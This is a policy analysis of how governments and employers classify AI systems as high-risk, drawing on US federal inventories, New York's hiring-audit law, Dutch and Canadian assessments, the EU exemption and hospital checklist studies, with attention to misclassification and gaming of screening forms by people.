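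HHS labeled two of its AI uses high impact. One checks the identity of adults who apply to care for unaccompanied migrant children, and the other verifies identities for the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. Neither was in operation, and neither is a medical tool, judging by their descriptions in FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*.

HHS marked 13 other uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Even if it had reversed all 13 decisions, it would have had only 15 high-impact uses, or about 3% of its inventory. Any large number of misses must therefore be among the uses that HHS never presumed to be high-impact, for which officials did not have to give a reason.

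One possible example is "Scholarship Insight", a planned tool that would read essays from applicants for health-service scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". HHS had flagged it as affecting rights or safety in 2024, but the 2025 inventory doesn't mark it even as presumed high-impact. A first score could easily determine which applications get a careful reading. But if staff later read and score every essay themselves, the AI might not be a principal basis for the award. The inventory entry alone isn't enough to tell whether the tool is high-impact.

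Veterans Affairs may also be labelling too many uses as high-impact. Government Executive lists a call-centre voicebot and a network security tool among the department's high-impact uses. California's stem cell agency, by contrast, withdrew a security tool because it did not materially affect anyone. The Veterans Affairs security tool can enforce its findings automatically, which might justify the label. But a high share of flagged uses does not show that a department catches the right ones.

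### Offices that read the same rule differently

Comparing departments always mixes differences in mission with differences in interpretation. Brookings also found disagreements within departments, where mission is a weaker explanation.

Two agencies in the Department of Homeland Security described their AI in almost the same way but reached opposite conclusions about whether it was high-impact. Immigration and Customs Enforcement determined that uses presumed to be high-impact were not if the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labelled such uses high-impact, while noting that the output was not the "sole basis" for action.

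These phrases set different thresholds. Suppose a border officer relies about equally on a risk score, an interview and a passport check. The score could well be *a* principal basis for the decision, which is all that OMB's definition requires, even though it is not the sole basis and arguably not *the* principal basis. An official who misremembers "a" as "the" may therefore clear a system that the rule covers.

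The Department of Justice listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, twice. One office called it high-impact and another did not. PATTERN predicts whether federal prisoners will reoffend, and earlier reports linked it to decisions about early release. Both labels could be right if, for example, one office uses the scores only for research. If both offices use the scores for the same decisions, at least one label is wrong, and anyone who trusted the second office's entry would have missed the tool.

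Some disagreements depend on how narrowly an official describes a system's output. FedScoop reported in January 2026 that Homeland Security had decided ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir, was not high-impact because its outputs were "limited to normalized address data". The effect could still be large if immigration officers used these formatted addresses to decide where to look for someone. A checklist that covers only the output will miss this, so it should also cover what the user does with the output.

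Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She thought it much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question would flag more systems, probably including many that don't need a full review, but two offices assessing the same system would be more likely to give the same answer.

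### What happened when the wording changed

In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" labels with the single high-impact category. According to Brookings, the old labels covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the new category covers AI that is the principal basis for one. The change created a natural experiment because many of the same uses appear in the 2024 inventory under the old rules and in the 2025 inventory under the new ones.

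Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the 207 with a rights or safety flag in 2024, 175 (85%) carried the high-impact label in 2025 and 32 lost their flag. Another eight, unflagged in 2024, gained the high-impact label. The 32 that lost their flag included nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, among them tools that help FBI field offices decide which threats to deal with first.

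If changes in either direction had been equally likely, a split as uneven as 32 to 8 would occur less than once in 5,000 times, so random relabelling is unlikely to explain it. For more than half of the 32, agencies said that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. If those explanations are accurate, the "principal basis" test removed between about 8% and 15% of the old flags.

The wording may not be the only cause, because it changed less than this comparison suggests. The legal website Just Security quotes the 2024 definition of rights-impacting AI, which already used the phrase "a principal basis". The Biden-era rules must therefore have contained both phrases, and agencies could have cleared some of the 32 uses under the old definition too. Perhaps removing the looser phrase drew attention to the stricter one. Officials may also have read the existing words differently because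 a new administration wanted faster adoption.

No comparison group of agencies kept the old rules, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Some tools had also changed. In 2024, HHS reported a tool that would read reports about the safety of migrant children and recommend which to handle first. A similar entry in 2025 describes a tool that extracts information and checks that forms are complete, but doesn't mention priorities. If HHS removed the ranking feature, the tool became less risky and HHS had good reason to lower its class. If HHS only rewrote the description, the children face the same risk with fewer safeguards.

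The two HHS entries have different names, so matching by name would not have connected them. Brookings could match only about 59% of the 351 uses that agencies had flagged in 2024. The other 144 had ended, changed their names or disappeared from the inventory for some other reason. The true number of downgrades could therefore be well above 32.

The share of inventoried uses that were flagged fell from 16.5% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025, although their number rose from 351 to 445. The fall in the share is misleading because much of it came from NASA, which had reported only 18 uses in 2024 and added hundreds of research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share would have been 13.9%.

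None of the 32 downgrades is necessarily a miss, since a use can be rights-impacting under one rule and correctly fall outside the next. Such rule changes make it hard to track a screen's accuracy over time. Suppose a form catches 70 of 100 high-risk systems, and the government then narrows its definition to exclude 20 of them, including 15 that the form had missed. The form now catches 65 of 80, so its sensitivity rises from 70% to 81%, although the form is the same and no system is safer.

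### What followed a high-impact label

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum safeguards in place for high-impact uses or end those uses. In mid-April, Brookings reported that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. That figure includes uses whose safeguards agencies described as still in progress, because the deadline had passed.

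The public register breaks down the answers for all 445 high-impact uses. Four of the eight safeguards it tracks are shown here.

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe against serious harm | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

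The last column looks worse than it is because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* requires these answers only for high-impact uses in full operation, and many of the 445 were pilots or still in development. At Veterans Affairs, only 90 of the 215 were in operation after the April deadline. The Brookings figure is more informative because it leaves out uses that did not yet have to comply.

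A missing answer also doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. An agency may have tested a tool thoroughly but failed to update a spreadsheet, and Veterans Affairs did fill in the safeguard fields for all 90 uses around the deadline. The 85% may overstate the problem, then, even for uses in operation. But agencies reported on themselves, so "in place" is no better evidence than a tick on a surgical checklist. The appeal figures are worrying even at face value. Of the 94 uses for which agencies gave an answer and considered an appeal process applicable, only 16 had one.

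Other agencies changed the label or the status of a use instead of completing the safeguards. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done about the deadline and found several such changes:

- The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.
- The Environmental Protection Agency removed it from an AI records management system.
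- Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses out of operation, either retiring them or returning them to an earlier stage.

As a result, none of the seven uses had to meet the safeguard requirements. This may not have been evasion, even in the first two cases, where the label was removed just as it became burdensome. Copilot is a general office assistant, and most of what people do with it would not be a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. A records system could easily have been labeled by mistake. A deadline also gives officials a good reason to check old labels, so honest corrections would cluster around it as well.

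If officials were simply being more careful, they should have upgraded some uses too. FedScoop mentions no upgrades, although it didn't set out to list every change. Three downgrades are also very few compared with 445 designations. They show that agencies can avoid the safeguards by changing a label, but they don't show that many agencies did so.

The four changes at Veterans Affairs are more encouraging, because the department took those uses out of operation instead of relabelling them. The Department of Labor also said it had paused or ended every use that fell short of federal standards. These are among the few signs in the inventories that a label changed what an agency did. The effect on the public is unknown, because the inventories don't record whether the tools had been causing harm or what replaced them.

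The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security did not publicly meet the deadline and had posted no updated inventory when FedScoop checked. Homeland Security published one in July. A policy lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the effort but called the revisions "puzzling and uneven", FedScoop reported.

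### New disputes over hiring and fraud

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management told agencies that most uses of AI in hiring, including evaluating applicants, are generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the office reasons that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, that review justifies the decision, so the AI output is generally not a principal basis for it.

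The office wanted to help agencies it considered overly cautious, and its concern was reasonable, since drafting a job advertisement with AI probably doesn't need an appeal process. Applicant evaluation is a harder case because OMB's presumed categories include hiring and pre-employment screening. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the guidance was generally positive but called applicant evaluation its "most striking example". An AI summary or recommendation can influence who gets a job even when a person makes the final choice.

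The exception also depends on how officials use the tool in practice, which an intake form can't show. Suppose an AI tool ranks 300 applicants and an official has an afternoon to choose ten for interview. The official could intend to review each file independently and still read only the top 20. The tool's owner would have described the planned process correctly on the form, but the ranking would have eliminated the other 280 applicants.

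California, by contrast, listed a similar tool as high-risk. The State University's custom GPT for job applications only helped staff identify applicants who met the minimum qualifications, and people reviewed its output. An organisation that used the federal form would probably clear this tool, even though California's form would flag it.

A similar disagreement over fraud detection arose between the Small Business Administration (SBA) and its inspector general. The SBA published its first AI inventory only in March 2026. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, SBA officials could not determine why there had been no earlier inventories, citing poor documentation and staff turnover. The new inventory listed no high-impact uses.

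In September, the inspector general criticised the SBA over a pilot programme missing from the inventory. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the pilot was meant to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans, and the inspector general considered it high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. FedScoop links the pilot to a $300,000 contract with Palantir.

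The inspector general has the stronger case on the published facts. OMB's presumed categories include loan decisions and detecting fraudulent use of government services. The managers might argue that a flag only starts an investigation by a person. But California's employment department also says that people review every output of its fraud tool, and it now reports the tool as high-risk. The 2020 pause in benefits shows how much harm a fraud flag can do before anyone has established that a claim is false.

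OMB exempts small, temporary pilots from the minimum safeguards if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, but agencies must still list them in the inventory. The SBA had also moved beyond a trial by then, having announced in July that it was formalising its fraud prevention pilot with Palantir and deploying the software to help identify, investigate and prosecute fraud (SBA, 2026).

The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a process for collecting every AI use across the agency and a better way to identify the high-impact ones. The agency needs both because better questions would not have caught a pilot that nobody had entered in the inventory, and entering it would not have been enough while managers believed that a fraud flag was not high-impact.

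## Audits and evidence of gaming

Managers at the SBA may have left their fraud pilot out of the inventory because they misunderstood the rules, never got round to entering it, or wanted to avoid the safeguards. An outsider can't tell which, since in each case they would see only a risky system that had not been reviewed.

Gaming means shaping the answers, or the system itself, to get a lower risk class without lowering the risk. An honest error is a wrong answer from someone trying to give the right one. People may leave a form blank because they forgot it, didn't know the rule or were evading it, and the blank form alone doesn't show which.

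Auditors can find missing forms if they have a list of systems from another source, such as purchase records. They can find wrong answers by reclassifying the systems themselves. To show that an owner gamed the checklist, they also need some sign of what the owner knew or wanted, such as an email, an earlier draft of the form, or a suspicious number of scores just below a cutoff.

### Employers who decide whether a law applies to them

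New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The employer also judges whether the law covers its tool. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

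For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found audits from 18 employers (5%), notices from 13 (3%), and both from 11. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

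These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing document. An employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It might still be looking for an auditor, have a finished audit that it prefers not to publish, send notices only by email or post, or have put the documents where the students didn't find them. Only withholding a finished audit is clearly deliberate. The researchers call it "null compliance" when nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing document breaks the law.

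The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which nobody knows. If one in ten did, the 18 audits would be about 46% of those required, and if half did, they would be 9%. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, but the researchers had no power to check.

Some employers told candidates that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools. That alone doesn't exempt them, because the law also covers tools whose output is given more weight than any other criterion. A lawyer may have chosen the word deliberately, or a personnel manager may have misremembered the rule.

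*Null Compliance* contains better evidence of deliberate evasion in its account of the published audits. The audits report impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. A ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination under a rule of thumb from US employment law. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But people in the audit industry told interviewers for a companion study that many hiring tools, perhaps most, have ratios below that threshold. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

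These clients presumably knew that the law applied to them. They also had a reason to keep quiet, since the fines come to at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more. The owner in the earlier incentive model weighed a penalty against the cost of a review, but for these clients an honest answer may also become evidence against them in a lawsuit.

The auditors' accounts are second-hand and don't say how many clients were involved. The published ratios and the auditors' impressions also differ less than they seem to, because a tool can break the rule for one group and pass for all the others. And a client who withholds a finished audit classified its tool correctly at the triage stage, then evaded the later duty to publish it. The accounts therefore show that some employers were willing to avoid the law, but not how many did so by misclassifying their tools.

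### The city's checks and the state's

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, later examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

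If all 17 potential violations were real and included the one the city found, the city had caught about 6%. This figure is rough because the auditors called the problems only potential violations, and one company could have had several. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies published the results. The city's reviewers had mostly not used their own formal procedures or asked the city's technology office for help.

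This comparison provides useful evidence about the city's reviewers but almost none about self-classification. All 32 companies had published bias audits, so nearly all of them had presumably accepted that the law applied. Checking them again could not reveal an employer that had wrongly ruled itself out. Timko and Schmidt report that the state's auditors also searched recent federal employment discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission for companies that might be covered, but those records include only companies that have already faced a case or complaint. A fuller check would take other companies with no published audit and find out what software they used and how much weight they gave it.

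The city did not routinely follow up federal cases and relied mainly on the complaints it received. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most callers can't reach the department.

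The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a way of finding violations without them. An employer that wrongly decides the law does not cover it will probably remain hard to find, because it gives applicants no notice that might prompt a complaint.

The city has a similar problem with its own AI. A separate Comptroller audit found that city agencies report their own tools and that some risk assessments take place on a "consultative or voluntary basis", according to City & State (2026). An agency that skips a voluntary assessment breaks no rule, so auditors who find assessments missing have not necessarily found error or evasion.

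### Dutch systems without an assessment

The best figures on missing assessments come from the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). For that report, 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. By their own account, they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these systems. They had published only 5%, or about 22 systems, in the national register of algorithms.

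Many of the unassessed systems may not have affected anyone yet. DutchNews (2024) reports that 167 of the 433 were experiments and 120 were in regular use. The organisations also had little practice, since 88% of them used no more than three systems. But they supplied the information themselves, so the true number of systems without an assessment could be higher if they overlooked any.

The organisations classed most of their systems as minimal-risk, often without a formal assessment. One organisation, quoted in slides on the audit by van Noordt (2024), explained that it had classed relatively simple AI, and AI with no effect outside the organisation, as minimal-risk, and advanced image and text processing as limited-risk. It expected to move some systems to other classes once it had classified them properly.

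The organisation was candid, so gaming is an unlikely explanation, but its method could easily produce wrong answers. The AI Act classifies listed systems by their use, and even a simple model can do serious harm. The Dutch government set up its register after the childcare benefits scandal, in which officials used algorithms to pick out suspected fraudsters and wrongly accused thousands of people. This organisation's rule could put a simple scoring model in the minimal class even if a tax office used it to choose which parents to investigate.

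The Court of Audit also concluded that government organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. Its spokesman, Ewout Irrgang, told a Dutch broadcaster that there was "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky". According to the slides, which are more cautious, there "might be an incentive to downplay" the risk classes. An incentive is a good reason to look for gaming, but the published findings don't identify a system that an organisation knowingly put in too low a class.

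### A threshold form that three agencies got past

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has a two-stage privacy process that closely resembles AI triage. Staff first complete a short form, the *Privacy Threshold Analysis*, and the DHS Privacy Office then decides whether the project needs a full Privacy Impact Assessment. This should be harder to game than self-classification, because staff supply the facts but don't choose the result.

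Even so, DHS OIG (2023), the department's inspector general, found that Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service had bought sensitive location data from mobile phones and used it without an approved full assessment. *DHS Disregards Internal Policies and Avoids Fourth Amendment Protections* (Villegas Bravo, 2024) reports that the agencies searched the data at least 71,000 times in the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. The agencies bought data, not an AI system, but the case shows how staff can get past a short form.

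At ICE, a purchase request goes to a privacy officer only if the buyer ticks a box saying that the product involves certain kinds of sensitive information or access. ICE considered the records "anonymized" and therefore not sensitive, so its request went straight to the purchasing office without going to a privacy officer. Yet ICE and Customs and Border Protection both used the records to link phones to particular people.

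The agencies gave other reasons for starting before the full assessments were approved. Customs and Border Protection and ICE said they believed a current threshold analysis was enough while staff prepared the full assessment. The Secret Service waited six months for approval and then decided its operational needs came first.

The Secret Service plainly knew that it needed the assessment. Its decision was deliberate, but it wasn't gaming, because nobody shaped an answer to get a lower risk class. ICE's claim that its data was anonymous comes closer to gaming. An owner might choose the word "anonymized" to get through a screen, and ICE's own use of the data contradicted it. But the advertising industry also describes these phone identifiers as anonymous, so an official could have believed it. Villegas Bravo, who writes for a group that campaigns against such surveillance, calls ICE's position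 erroneous. The published facts support that criticism, but they don't establish gaming.

Customs and Border Protection used the data from December 2018 to September 2023, but DHS (2024) did not announce the full assessment until August 2024, too late to protect anyone. DHS OIG still lists as open its recommendation that ICE stop using such data until the assessments are approved.

### A score that falls when mitigation rises

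In Canada, departments can lower a system's risk class by describing their safeguards. In the government's May 2026 questionnaire, the risk questions give a raw impact score of up to 169 points, and the mitigation questions give up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 or more), the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I covers results up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV up to 100%.

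Suppose a department has a system with a raw score of 95.

| | With 61 mitigation points | With 62 mitigation points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of available mitigation points | 79% | 81% |
| Score after any deduction | 95 | 80.75 |
| Share of 169 | 56% | 48% |
| Impact level | III (high) | II (moderate) |

The first 61 mitigation points have no effect on the score, but the 62nd lowers it by more than 14 points and moves the system down a level. A department with 61 points therefore has a strong reason to revisit its answers on consultation, data quality or privacy, while one with 40 has almost none.

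The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and only if its raw score is not far above a boundary. It moves systems from Level II to Level I at raw scores of about 44 to 49, from Level III to Level II at about 86 to 99, and from Level IV to Level III at about 128 to 149. Because the deduction is a percentage, these ranges widen as the raw score rises, so Level IV systems have the widest range in which better mitigation answers can change the level.

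A department that honestly claims this rule's deduction for safeguards isn't gaming it. Good safeguards lower risk, and a government may want to reward departments for adding them. But the deduction can also lower a system's impact level, which determines how much outside review and human involvement the system needs. A department could earn the deduction largely through good data and privacy practices and then face weaker requirements for human involvement, which guards against different mistakes. If it merely overstated its safeguards, it would get the lower level without reducing risk.

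Another instruction is that a department should choose the option with the lowest score if it doesn't know the answer to a question, so it can lower its score by not finding out. Suppose the department with 95 raw points had never asked its supplier about four features of the system, each worth 3 points if present. Following the instruction, it would choose the lowest option four times and get a raw score of 83, which is 49% and therefore Level II, even without a mitigation deduction. For mitigation questions, not knowing can raise the final score instead, because a department gets no credit for safeguards it isn't sure about.

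Departments must be ready to show documents on request and must publish their final results, so a false answer carries some risk. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) describes how immigration lawyer William Tao used documents published with one assessment to learn how the government sorts work permit applications. Outsiders can challenge published answers in ways they can't challenge an internal form, but they still can't easily tell whether a department consulted the people it says it did.

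Kaye also gives reasons to expect honest errors. Benoit Deshaies, who helps oversee the tool, acknowledged that the assessments vary in quality. IT departments often completed the early ones, and Deshaies thought technical staff without a background in law or social effects might be poorly equipped for the task. Departments don't have to work with the central team that runs the tool.

At least one department gained nothing from its mitigation answers. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that sorts work on employment insurance claims show a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The tool made no deduction, and the system was already at Level I. One case can't show how other departments behave, but many systems, like this one, are far from a point where gaming would help.

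### The EU exemption

A provider can claim the AI Act's Article 6(3) exemption for a listed use without prior approval, but it must document its reasoning and register the system.

The Commission's proposal to end this registration failed after the EU's data protection bodies objected, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). The amendments, published on 24 July 2026, kept a simplified registration duty, so regulators still have a list of the providers that claim the exemption. Without that list, an authority would have to find a system itself before it could question the provider's claim.

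The public will see only part of the list. The pre-amendment text of Article 49 of the EU AI Act puts registrations for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. Journalists could not use the list to check police or border systems the way CalMatters checked California's survey.

Registration could also shift gaming to the earlier question of whether a use is listed at all. Only listed uses have to be in the database, so a provider that wants to avoid attention might describe its CV-ranking tool as general office software. Regulators who look only at the registered exemptions may therefore end up checking the more honest providers.

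The Commission's draft guidelines on classification contain several rules against this kind of manoeuvre. They treat the exemption as narrow and base a system's purpose on its documentation and marketing as well as the provider's description. A provider can't avoid the high-risk class with a general clause in its terms that forbids sensitive uses if its other materials make those uses feasible and foreseeable. It also can't divide an AI agent into small parts that each qualify for the exemption, because the classification applies to the combined system.

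These rules suggest that the Commission expects some providers to try such things, but they aren't evidence that any provider has. There can't be much evidence so far, because the duties that an exemption would remove don't apply yet.

### What bunching can reveal

Researchers have measured gaming of a threshold much more directly in English ambulance services. The government set a target for ambulances to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and published ratings depended partly on it. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

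Without an eight-minute target, the number of ambulance calls at each response time should change gradually from one minute to the next. Some services recorded a spike of responses just inside eight minutes and far fewer just outside. The spike alone doesn't prove dishonesty, since crews might have hurried to arrive in time, but inspectors found that about a third of the ambulance services had altered response times to bring them under the limit.

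Bevan and Hood also reported that the share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% in some services to over 50% in others. Patients can't have differed that much between regions. A service could affect its results by changing which calls the target covered, much as an AI owner can by deciding that a system is outside the rules. Here too, some of the variation may have come from honest differences in how services interpreted the categories.

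Researchers could look for the same pattern in Canada. If departments were adjusting their answers, published scores would cluster just below 25%, 50% and 75%, and mitigation scores would cluster just above 80%. But Kaye counted only 22 published assessments by August 2024. If the scores were spread evenly, about three would fall within five points below a boundary by chance, and six or more would do so about one time in ten.

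The test works only for forms with a score. If a form has seven yes-or-no questions and any "yes" flags the system, a reviewer can't tell from the form alone whether seven "no" answers are true.

### How strong the evidence is

There is good evidence that owners can game AI screens, but little proof that they do it deliberately. The auditors' accounts from New York are the strongest evidence of intent, but they concern employers that accepted that the law applied and then withheld results. ICE's claim about anonymous data is the clearest example of a convenient answer that got a purchase past a screen, but it was not an AI case and may have been a mistake. The US agencies that removed high-impact labels near a deadline may have been correcting errors.

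Missing assessments are much better documented than gaming, at least in the Netherlands, where the organisations themselves reported them. It also takes less evidence to attribute a misclassification to honest error, because participants in the Delft experiment got more than a quarter of the easy cases wrong even though they had nothing to gain. An organisation that finds a misclassified system should probably suspect confusion before dishonesty.

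Hardly anyone has looked for gaming in a way that could find it, so these audits do not show that it is rare. New York State's auditors re-examined companies that had already accepted the law and looked for others in federal cases and complaints, while the Dutch auditors relied on what organisations told them. Neither method is likely to detect an owner who gave a false answer.

A large organisation could measure gaming by sending its intake form to 800 system owners and telling a random half that auditors will check some of the answers. Suppose 14% of the warned owners declared a high-risk system, compared with 8% of the others. The warning would have changed some answers, though perhaps only by making honest people read more carefully. The organisation could also compare the two groups' answers to simple factual questions, such as whether the system ranks job applicants. Owners rarely get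 those wrong by accident, so a large gap would be hard to explain without gaming.

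## Organisational conditions for a screen that works

The organisation has to make sure that system owners answer honestly and that reviewers have time to read the answers, because a form can do neither. Hospitals provide the best evidence on how to do this, because many have introduced much the same checklist with very different amounts of support. Comparing them shows which arrangements are associated with better results, but it can't prove which arrangement caused an improvement, because researchers did not assign the support at random. Another limitation is that these were execution checklists, not triage screens.

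### Team training in veterans' hospitals

In 2006, the US Veterans Health Administration began a national programme to train its surgical teams. Each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating room for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. They learned to challenge one another about risks and to hold a briefing before each operation and a debriefing after it, guided by a checklist that the hospital adapted to its needs. Trainers then coached each team in quarterly telephone interviews for a year.

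*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared 74 hospitals that had received the training with 34 that were still waiting for it. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18% in the trained hospitals, from 17 to 14 per 1,000 operations. In the others, they fell by 7%, from 15 to 14, which could easily be due to chance.

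The trained hospitals started with more deaths and the two groups finished level, as regression to the mean would produce. Neily and colleagues therefore matched hospitals with similar initial death rates, size and complexity. The reduction in the trained hospitals was about two and a half times as large as in the others before matching, and about one and a half times as large afterwards. Some bias may remain, because regional directors ranked their preferred training dates by how ready their hospitals were, and a hospital ready for training may be about to improve anyway.

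Deaths also fell by about 0.5 more per 1,000 operations for each extra quarter a hospital had been in the programme. That suggests the year of coaching mattered as well as the training day. Hospitals reported their own use of briefings, though, and nobody audited those reports. The training and the checklists were also introduced together, so the study can't separate their effects.

The programme was compulsory for the veterans' hospitals from January 2007. English intensive care staff had resented their infection programme as one more government order, but a compulsory programme can evidently still work. The veterans' hospitals received a good deal of help with theirs, and their directors had some say over the timing.

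### Who finished in South Carolina

South Carolina's programme was voluntary. All the state's hospitals were invited to complete twelve steps, according to the Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*. *Factors Associated with Effective Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist* (Singer, Berry and colleagues, 2024) reports that 64 of the 65 hospitals that performed surgery took part in at least one activity, but only 23 finished what they considered the active period.

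*Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compares 14 hospitals that had completed the whole programme by the end of 2013 with 44 others.

| Deaths within 30 days of inpatient surgery | 2010 | 2013 | Relative change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 hospitals that completed the programme | 3.38% | 2.84% | −16% |
| 44 other hospitals | 3.50% | 3.71% | +6% |

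The 22% reduction that Haynes and Gawande cite is the adjusted difference between these two changes. Roughly a quarter of it comes from the rise in the other hospitals, which was not statistically significant. If that rise was due to chance, the programme's effect was probably closer to 16%.

Death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the programme began, so the hospitals that finished were not simply continuing an earlier improvement, but they may have differed in other ways. *Scaling safety* (2018), a later study of the same programme, found that chief executives and physicians were more involved in hospitals that had implemented the checklist by 2017. Those hospitals also held more in-person meetings and teamwork training. Chief executives who get involved in a checklist programme are probably pushing for other improvements too, and some of those could have saved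 lives. A company that tests an AI intake form in its most enthusiastic department would also find it hard to tell whether the form caused a good result.

Singer and colleagues asked checklist project leaders in 32 hospitals what conditions they had managed to create. Commitment from senior management most clearly distinguished the hospitals that reported the most improvement from the rest, but it was also the condition that hospitals met least well on average. The same project leaders rated both the conditions and the improvement, so an enthusiastic leader would have given high scores for both. But in 13 hospitals where staff answered a separate survey, staff also reported more frequent checklist use where the project leaders' scores were higher.

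Only 24% of the leaders said that staff could easily find time for this kind of work, the lowest figure for any item. Even with training and coaching, teams completed all 12 checklist items in just 13% of 207 observed operations at ten hospitals, and at least 80% of the items in 47%. The observers worked at these hospitals and may have been lenient.

### Why staff cooperated in Michigan

The Michigan infection programme also relied on volunteers, but it put considerable pressure on them once they had joined. Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011), in *Explaining Michigan*, give six reasons for its success:

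- intensive care units joined because others had, and staying out began to look bad
- frequent meetings and calls turned the participants into a community whose members kept an eye on one another
- infection figures, and the story of a child who died after hospital errors, persuaded staff that infections were a problem they could solve
- the checklist and the supply cart changed daily routines and showed that management was serious
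- each unit could compare its own infection rate with everyone else's
- the programme's leaders had some sanctions

Each hospital's chief executive had to sign a commitment letter, and the hospital had to name a team leader who could spend about 10% of their time on the project. If a unit stopped sending data, the programme's leaders contacted the chief executive. If the data still didn't come, they asked the unit to withdraw, though no unit withdrew.

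If a doctor skipped a step while inserting a catheter and the nurse watching could not get them to stop, the nurse could call the programme's leaders. No nurse ever did, but some told colleagues at other hospitals that threatening to call had worked very well.

This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Dixon-Woods and colleagues developed it after the programme ended, without having observed the programme, and two of the five had helped to lead it. They may have overestimated the importance of what the leaders did and remembered.

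Researchers did observe the English programme, whose design had most of the same parts. *Explaining Matching Michigan* reports that staff in only eight of the 17 participating units understood that they should use the checklist during the insertion, and staff in only two consistently did so. Many staff thought they had already solved the problem, and on one unit somebody crossed out the title on the programme's file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

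Executives who got involved only to demand data could make things worse. A senior nurse said that after e-mails asking why the unit hadn't submitted its data, staff went "back to just tick boxing" and lost interest in how they inserted catheters. In the one unit that transformed its practice, a consultant arranged for senior nurses to watch insertions and interrupt anyone who made a mistake, including consultants. Elsewhere, a junior doctor had inserted catheters wearing only gloves, because a consultant did it that way and would not allow anything else.

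These observations suggest that ward staff need both permission and backing to stop a senior colleague. They don't show that Michigan's methods would have cut infections in England further. Practice was already good in many of the units that changed little, and the two units outside the programme used much the same procedures.

### A letter from the hospital director

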